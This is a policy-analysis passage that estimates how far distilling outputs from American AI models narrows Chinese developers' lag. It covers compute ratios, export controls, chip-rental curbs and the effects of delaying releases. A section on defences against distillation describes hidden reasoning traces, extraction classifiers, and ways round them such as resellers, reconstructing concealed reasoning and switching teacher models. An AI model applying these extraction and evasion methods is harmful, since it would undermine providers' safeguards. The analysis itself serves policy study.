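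The effect of distillation could be larger than the residual, because some omitted factors, such as unreliable chips and late access to methods, hold Chinese developers back. Without distillation, these handicaps would put them more than 13 months behind, so distillation would have to recover more than the residual to produce the gap that analysts observe. The factors that make the residual too large, especially uncounted chips and inflated scores, seem more important overall, but nobody has measured either well enough to be sure.

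### Comparing Chinese developers with each other

Another approach would be to compare a Chinese developer that distils with one that doesn't. The analyst would not need to know how much compute American companies have. If the two developers are otherwise similar,

D = (the non-distiller's compute / the distiller's compute) × g^(m/12)

where m is the number of months by which the non-distiller trails the distiller. Suppose a company that doesn't distil has four times as much compute as a rival that does, but is two months behind it. With g at 12.9, D would be 4 × 1.53, or about 6.

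ByteDance is the obvious candidate for the company that doesn't distil, but an analyst would need reliable figures for how much compute ByteDance and a rival each use for research rather than for serving customers. ByteDance serves far more users than a startup such as Moonshot, so comparing their total chips would overestimate D. If ByteDance had secretly or indirectly learned from American models, the comparison would underestimate D.

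This comparison would at least avoid some of the errors in the residual method, because both companies work under the same export controls, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers. It would not control for differences in management or in what each company chooses to build, so a single pair couldn't settle the question.

### How the published estimates compare

Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times". If "several times" means a factor of three to five, distillation closes 48% to 70% of the gap as measured in months. At 3.25 months per doubling, that is 5.2 to 7.5 months, close to IFP's figure. This agreement is only modest support because the guess relies partly on the same DeepSeek results as IFP's estimate.

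Saif Khan's estimate is lower than IFP's in months but implies almost the same share. It is lower only because Hindustan Times starts from an observed gap of three to six months. If the gap would exactly double without distillation, distillation closes half of the gap that would otherwise exist, and D is the square root of R, or 4 when R is 16. Khan says the gap could almost double, so his D would be slightly below 4. The newspaper gives no method for his estimate, and there is no sign that he reached it independently of IFP.

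ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without any fast-following. This estimate starts from IFP's work, so it isn't an independent measurement either. It may also be too low. If IFP already assumed that methods spread freely when it estimated a 13-month gap from compute, Chinese developers who could not copy any American methods would be further behind than that. Each month of delay in methods adds about 0.4 months to the gap, so getting every method a year late would add nearly five months. The gap without fast-following might then be closer to 18 months than 14.

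ChinaTalk also thinks that American companies' real lead is about two months longer than it appears because they hold back finished models. In the residual method, this correction raises the observed gap from seven months to nine, which leaves only four of the 13 months to explain and lowers the estimate of distillation's effect. ChinaTalk instead adds the benefit of fast-following to the observed gap, so the same correction would lengthen the estimated gap without fast-following. With a real lead of nine months and a benefit of 6.5 months, that gap would be 15.5 months. This is possible, but compute alone would then have to account for more than IFP says it does.

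Mozilla estimates the gap at three to six months, and Tom's Hardware writes that it could grow to nine, which implies that Chinese developers could lose three to six months. The article attributes this growth to restrictions on distillation in one place and to wider developments, including export controls, in another, so the figure does not isolate distillation's effect.

This table converts the published judgements to the same units using 3.25 months per doubling, except for Khan's D, which comes from his share at a ratio of 16.

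| Source | What Chinese developers would lose | Published judgement | Equivalent D | Months recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Distillation (covert distillation, according to ChinaTalk) | Half the gap | 4 | 6.5 |
| Epoch AI | Training on rivals' outputs | A tenfold compute gap narrows "several times" | 3 to 5 | 5.2 to 7.5 |
| Khan | Distillation | The gap almost doubles | Just under 4 | Just under 3 to 6 |
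| ChinaTalk | All fast-following | 6–7 months becomes 13–14 | 4.4 | About 7 |
| Tom's Hardware | Distillation, and perhaps chips | 3–6 months becomes 9 | 1.9 to 3.6 | 3 to 6 |

The close agreement between the figures in this table is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them come from IFP or from the same few experiments, and an error in those would affect them all.

Other published judgements do not include numbers. The American security agencies call distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy and say that it makes development "significantly shorter". Chan told Congress that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress and can improve models only to a limited extent. Both statements are compatible with a D of 4. Recovering half of a 13-month gap would be a significant saving, but Chinese developers' own work would still explain most of what they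 can do.

IFP's estimate is also compatible with Beren's claim that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Since 2023 Chinese developers have reproduced about three years of improvement in the best models, and 6.5 months is less than a fifth of that. Beren does accept that data from frontier models gives a model an excellent start in reasoning, especially if developers include it early in training.

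### Which disagreements are about evidence

Some disagreements would remain even if a Chinese developer trained the same flagship model with and without distilled data and published the results. The IFP and ChinaTalk totals could still differ, because one covers only distillation and the other covers all fast-following.

The dispute with the sceptics is partly about evidence. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, calls the likely impact of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February "very mixed" and adds that nobody knows how much other use went undetected. If distillation only gives a model its first successes, which reinforcement learning could soon produce anyway, D might be around 1.5, and the expected gap at a ratio of 16 would be 11.1 months.

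Someone who believes this has to explain why the observed gap is more than four months shorter. The real compute ratio could be about 6, or the frontier's effective compute could be growing almost 80-fold a year. A third possibility is that Chinese developers have other advantages equivalent to 2.7 times as much compute, perhaps from a mixture of uncounted chips, good engineering and inflated scores. A ratio of 6 seems too low for leading developers, and the evidence for 80-fold growth comes from catch-up rates that already include distillation. The mixture is more plausible because each part could be fairly small.

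A large effect is also hard to reconcile with the observed gap. If D were 10, the expected gap at a ratio of 16 would be only 2.2 months. An observed gap of 6.5 months would then require some other handicap, equivalent to Chinese developers having only two-fifths as much compute as analysts think. Unreliable chips and late access to methods might account for part of that. A D between 2 and 4 requires a much smaller contribution from other factors and fits the experiments better than either extreme. With g at 12.9, a D in that range means that distillation recovers about 3 to 6.5 months.

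## What gap remains if chip supply or access to American models changes

At 3.25 months per doubling, a Chinese developer that loses half its chips falls back by 3.25 months. If the distillation multiplier is 4, a developer that loses distillation falls back by 6.5 months, the same as if it had lost three-quarters of its chips. This table applies the formula to several compute ratios. A ratio of 16 roughly matches the present situation.

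| Compute ratio | Gap with a D of 4 | Gap without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.75 months | 16.25 months |
| 16 | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 8 | 3.25 months | 9.75 months |
| 4 | 0 | 6.5 months |
| 2 | −3.25 months | 3.25 months |

The ratio would reach 32 if Chinese developers lost half their chips, or if American developers doubled theirs while Chinese developers added none. The gap in chip production is widening. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese developers also use foreign chips and chips from earlier years, so the ratio of chips in use changes more slowly.

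The table uses IFP's multiplier of 4 without adjustment. Suppose D is 2, and another factor of two comes from uncounted chips, inflated scores and other advantages. Chinese developers would still be 6.5 months behind today, but without distillation they would be 9.75 months behind instead of 13. Losing half their chips would set them back 3.25 months in either case, so forecasts about chips depend less on the dispute over how much distillation helps.

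These are also long-run figures, because the backward-looking gap can grow by at most one month per month, even if Chinese models stop improving. If Chinese progress fell to half the American pace, the gap would take 13 months to grow from 6.5 months to 13.

Anthropic claims that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in its chip controls and stopping distillation. The lower figure is close to the 13 months that the formula gives without distillation. A 24-month lead would need a compute ratio of about 167, which seems hard to reach by 2028. The United States produces 50 to 100 times as much computing power as China, according to IFP. If Chinese developers lost every foreign chip, including those already in their data centres, the ratio between leading developers might be 80 to 160, for a gap of 20 to 24 months. Anthropic also expects the best models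 to speed up the research of the companies that own them. The formula leaves out this effect, which could lengthen the gap.

### The limit set by the teacher

The formula fails in the lower rows of the table. With a ratio of 4 and a D of 4, it gives a gap of zero. With a ratio of 2, it implies that Chinese developers get three months ahead by imitating models worse than their own.

A developer can't start training a student model until it has access to the teacher, and training then takes time. Suppose an American company holds back a finished model for two months, and a Chinese developer then needs one month to collect data and three to train, the length Epoch AI assumes for a training run. The Chinese model reaches the teacher's level four months after the teacher's release and six months after the American company finished it. Actual gaps are similar. AI Under Heaven says Chinese equivalents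 arrive roughly four to six months after American releases, and the shortest gap in Epoch AI's data is four months.

Four months is not a strict minimum. A developer that only adds distilled data to an existing model can finish sooner, and one with enough chips can keep up without distillation.

Imitation alone also can't take a student model past its teacher. Epoch AI argues that a developer with little compute has to find better methods and data than its rivals to overtake them. According to Hindustan Times, ByteDance's founder gave a similar reason for banning distillation. Still, a student that has caught up can continue training with its own reinforcement learning, so imitation may bring a developer close enough to overtake its rivals by other means.

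D therefore has to shrink as the gap closes. At a compute ratio of 4, compute alone would put the developer 6.5 months behind. If imitation can't reduce the gap below 4 months, the remaining gap is 4 to 6.5 months. Distillation then saves at most 2.5 months, which corresponds to a D of 1.7.

On the same assumption, the four-month limit begins to matter at a ratio of about 9. As the ratio falls from there to a little over 2, more chips would barely shorten the gap, but they would make the developer less dependent on American models. At the lower ratio, the developer could stay within four months of the frontier without distillation.

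### What lifting the export controls would do

If export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, as the AI Futures Project estimates, removing the controls would let the same budget buy 1.6 times as much. The compute ratio would fall from 16 to 10, shortening the gap by 2.2 months, to 4.3 months with a D of 4 or 10.8 months without distillation.

The project also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. Combined with the higher price, this means they bought 6.4 times less computing power. Measured in doublings, the price accounts for a quarter of that difference and the lower spending for the other three-quarters. Only if the controls are not themselves a reason for the low spending does a lack of money seem to hold Chinese companies back more than the controls do.

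The 60% figure is also uncertain. Blablová and Rahman found that Huawei's Ascend 910B was about a third as fast as Nvidia's H100 but also cost a third as much, so buyers got about the same raw arithmetic speed per dollar. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that American restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That penalty would be worth 3.25 to 6.5 months. CSIS takes him to be referring to training large models on the H800, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, so his estimate may not apply to the chips that Chinese companies use now.

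Chinese budgets would probably change if Washington lifted the controls. A 60% price increase poorly describes a shortage in which companies can't buy the best chips in large numbers at any normal price. Liang said in 2024 that money had "never been the problem" and that the bans on chip shipments were. Companies that could buy good chips freely would have more reason to spend, and they could serve more customers and use the revenue to buy more chips. If Chinese developers doubled their budgets and the price penalty disappeared, they would have 3.2 times as much compute. The ratio would fall to 5 and the gap without distillation to 7.5 months.

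But budgets might not grow that much. Anthropic says Chinese developers lack revenue and capital as well as chips. Beijing might also keep discouraging purchases of American chips, as 80,000 Hours reports it did with the H200.

More chips for China would also mean fewer for American companies, at least for a while, because Nvidia can't make enough to meet demand. But the American loss would have little additional effect on the gap. Suppose American developers have 160 units of compute and Chinese developers have 10. If 10 newly made units go to China, the ratio falls from 16 to 8. If those units come out of the American supply instead, it falls to 7.5, which narrows the gap by another 0.3 months.

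Gregory Allen goes much further in the CSIS paper, writing that it is "entirely possible" that China would already lead in AI if the controls had never existed. Before October 2022, he says, leading Chinese firms were producing more AI patents than their American counterparts, publishing nearly as many highly cited papers, and spending nearly as much on data centres. If they had kept spending as much as American firms and paying the same prices, the compute ratio would be about 1, and the formula would predict no gap.

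Allen's view and the two-month estimate differ mainly in how much they assume Chinese companies would have spent without the controls. The two-month estimate keeps Chinese spending at today's level, while Allen's view holds only if that spending would have kept pace with an American boom that had hardly begun when the controls took effect. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment for 2025, nearly 50% more than the year before. Chinese companies would surely have spent more than they do now, but it seems unlikely that they would have matched that. A gap several months shorter than today's therefore seems more plausible than a Chinese lead.

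For the first year the controls had little effect, because Nvidia could still sell China the H800 and the similar A800, which were nearly as good as the chips they replaced. The longest gap Epoch AI measured, 14 months, came soon afterwards, in the spring of 2024. This timing is not conclusive evidence against Allen, because chips take a long time to affect models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after Washington had banned their sale to China. Any change in chip policy could take as long to affect models.

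More chips might also help Chinese companies keep more graduates in China and attract some researchers back. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Higher pay is one reason, but Chinese companies also have too little compute for researchers to try out new ideas.

The AI Futures Project doubts that talent could make up for compute, arguing from its model of AI research that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would barely matter. But if returns diminish at a constant rate, the same model implies that four times as many researchers would make progress nearly twice as fast. Still, there's little evidence that China has such an advantage, and Qian notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

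Lifting the controls would also spare Chinese engineers the work of moving their software to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek is converting its code from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, according to Tom's Hardware. Looser controls could help China in the short term, but staying on Nvidia's chips could also make it more dependent on American suppliers later.

### The defences against distillation

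In 2026 both American models and American chips became harder for Chinese developers to use, so these predictions can be partly tested. The restrictions on models came first. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers send back through their APIs. They also moved to close a loophole, found in August, that had given Chinese firms access to reasoning traces. Anthropic now charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation, Hindustan Times reports.

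Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies that designed the defences, and part of the drop Anthropic reports may be due to distillers becoming better at hiding.

Even a real cut of 90% would affect companies very differently. By the rough conversion in an earlier section, Alibaba collected about 116 billion usable tokens from Claude in three months. A 90% cut would still leave it almost three times as much data as DeepSeek used to distil R1, while a 99% cut would leave about a quarter as much. For Moonshot AI, a 90% cut would leave less than two billion tokens. The benefit of distillation would probably fall less than the number of tokens, because a company with limited access can save it for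 its most valuable requests.

Chinese developers can also get around the defences. Resellers still offer access to Claude. ChinaTalk also describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

Developers can switch to other teachers too. Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because collecting data from Anthropic and OpenAI has become so difficult, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. How much Moonshot loses depends on how good the replacements are. If the best model it can still distil is two months behind the best American model, the defences have set its teacher back two months, a much smaller loss than having no teacher.

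The data that Chinese companies have already collected will also stay useful for a while. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese AI keeps the gains from each generation of American models that these companies distil. Since many of them publish their models, a developer that never had access to Claude can learn from the models of one that did. These gains will matter less as American frontier models improve, because data collected from older models doesn't contain examples of the newer models' skills.

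### The curbs on renting chips

The rental rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Operators that already rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences. The US Commerce Department has said it will review applications case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Some Chinese developers may therefore keep their rented chips until 17 February 2027, and others for longer.

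For China as a whole, the formula predicts a modest effect. If rented chips make up a quarter of Chinese computing power, as IFP's figure suggests, losing all of them would raise the ratio from 16 to about 21 and add 1.35 months to the gap. But the observed gap depends on the best Chinese model, and its developer may rely much more heavily on rented chips. A company that trained mostly abroad and lost three-quarters of its chips would fall another 6.5 months behind.

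Moonshot, for example, rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers foreign providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access abroad. The same person said that computing capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall, and that the company's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until around the middle of 2027.

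Longer intervals between releases widen the average gap even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot were the only leading Chinese developer and each of its releases were five months behind the frontier, the gap would average eight months with releases every six months and 11 months with releases once a year. In practice, other Chinese developers would release models in between.

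Moonshot has already lost some capacity. It reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is now trying to rent more in Europe. Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

### The delayed GLM model

Zhipu AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but it did not appear. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, attributes the company's delays to reduced access to advanced chips. The Reuters report gives more weight to obstacles to distillation. One of its sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly held up the model, and that the new rental rule could push its launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

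The timing supports the source. The rental rule took effect in the month Zhipu planned to release the model, and existing operators still had 90 days to get licences. The rule could therefore hardly have caused Zhipu to miss that date, although nervous data centre operators may have turned customers away early. The defences against distillation were in place by the autumn, when Zhipu would have been preparing GLM-5.5 for release.

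GLM-5.5's size could also explain the delay. It has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model underlying GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released in late November instead. Developers often run into trouble when they train a much larger model for the first time. A delay of a few weeks, explained by one anonymous source, is weak evidence about the size of D.

### Telling the causes apart

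Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the effects of the two kinds of restriction should appear at different times. Defences against distillation affect post-training, so they should slow the updates that companies release between flagship models. Limits on rented chips mainly affect the large pre-training runs that flagship models need, so their effects should take longer to appear.

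| If this is the main cause | What should happen | Who should fall behind most | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against distillation | Updates to existing models bring smaller gains, especially where American companies hide the most | Companies that relied most on American outputs | From late 2026 |
| Curbs on renting | Flagships arrive late or are smaller than planned | Companies that train abroad | From spring 2027 |
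| Faster American progress | American models pull ahead of everyone else's | All trailing developers, including those that neither distil nor rent | At each American release |
| Changes to the tests | The gap grows on revised indexes but not on older tests | Companies that do badly on the added tests | When the index changes |

Comparing Chinese companies with one another could help separate the effects of restricting chips from those of restricting access to American models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. Anthropic's counts suggest that both also distilled heavily, so if they fall behind, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

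Other companies are more useful for separating the effects of the rental curbs from those of the defences against distillation. ByteDance says it doesn't distil, and it uses Nvidia chips abroad, so the curbs should affect it but the defences should not. DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei to train on its chips, so the defences should affect them sooner and perhaps more. If DeepSeek and Zhipu slow down during the winter while ByteDance keeps its pace, losing access to distillation is the more likely cause. If ByteDance slows down in the second half of 2027, the curbs are the more likely cause. However, this comparison covers only three companies, and Zhipu also depends partly on rented chips, so the new rule may delay its next model too.

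The two causes also affect each other. A developer that gets less distilled data needs to do more reinforcement learning of its own, which takes more chips. Zhipu could truthfully blame a chip shortage for a delay that would not have happened if it had kept its access to Claude. A company with plenty of chips could lose distilled data with little visible delay.

Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months but names no forecaster or method. The gap would grow that much from 6.5 months if Chinese developers' chips or D fell by a factor of only 1.7, meaning they lost about 40% of their chips or D fell from 4 to about 2.4. A mix of smaller declines in both could have the same effect. A nine-month gap is also well within the past range in Epoch AI's data, so it could occur even if neither restriction had any effect.

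The prediction about chips will take longest to test. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but also expects Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions as developers adapt to domestic chips. So a wider gap in 2027 would not show how large the gap will be in 2030.

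### If American developers slow down

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a cycle of distillation and release explains the steady lag of Chinese models since early 2025 better than independent innovation does. But a constant ratio of Chinese to American compute would also produce a steady lag, so the pattern fits both explanations. Their predictions differ only if American progress changes speed. If it slowed, developers who mainly imitate would have to slow down too, while those who depend mainly on their own compute could keep going.

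This question is central to the debate over whether the United States can slow AI development for the sake of safety without falling behind China. In an essay that Qian quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Gregory Allen likewise said in 2025 that China could catch up "if the United States falls off its game", according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. mtslive's *America First* counters that if Chinese developers depend on American models for their progress, they won't necessarily take the lead when those models improve more slowly.

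Suppose American developers slow from doubling their effective compute every 3.25 months to doubling it every 6.5 months, while Chinese developers continue to double theirs every 3.25. If D stayed at 4, Chinese developers would catch up after 13 months. But imitation can't take them past the models they imitate, so to overtake American developers they would have to make up the whole 16-fold difference with their own compute and methods, which would take 26 months. It may take longer, because some of their methods come from American research, which would also have slowed.

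A one-time cut in American compute would reduce the American lead less. ChinaTalk points out that each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the previous one, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose relatively little ground. If they gave up half, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 16 to 8, and their lead would shrink by at most 3.25 months. The ratio would fall much further if Chinese companies could buy or rent the chips that American companies no longer used, so a policy of this kind would depend on export controls.

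If American companies delayed releases, they would continue to improve their models but give Chinese developers less to copy. In ChinaTalk's example, fast-following is worth about six months to Chinese developers. If American companies held their models back six months longer, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two sides might hardly change.

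Counting from the date an American company finishes a model gives a closer estimate of the effect. Suppose the company now releases the model two months after finishing it, and a Chinese developer matches it 6.5 months after release. The company then decides to extend the wait before release to eight months.

| Situation | Months from completion to Chinese match | Months from release to Chinese match |
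|---|---|---|
| Today, with a two-month wait | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Eight-month wait, if Chinese progress doesn't depend on releases | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Eight-month wait, if Chinese developers need the release to go faster than their own compute allows | 13 | 5 |

In the last row, the Chinese developer reaches the model's level after 13 months through its own work, before it would have finished imitating the released version. The American lead measured inside the companies grows by 4.5 months. But the gap by release date shrinks in both cases, and most published measures use release dates. On those measures, China would therefore appear to be catching up even when a delay had increased the real American lead.

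Delaying releases would work only if all the leading American companies took part. If Google released its models on time while the others waited, Chinese developers could distil Google's, as Moonshot has already started to do. Delays would also achieve less if the autumn's defences hold, because Chinese developers would then learn little from released models anyway. For the same reason, an American slowdown would do less to slow them.
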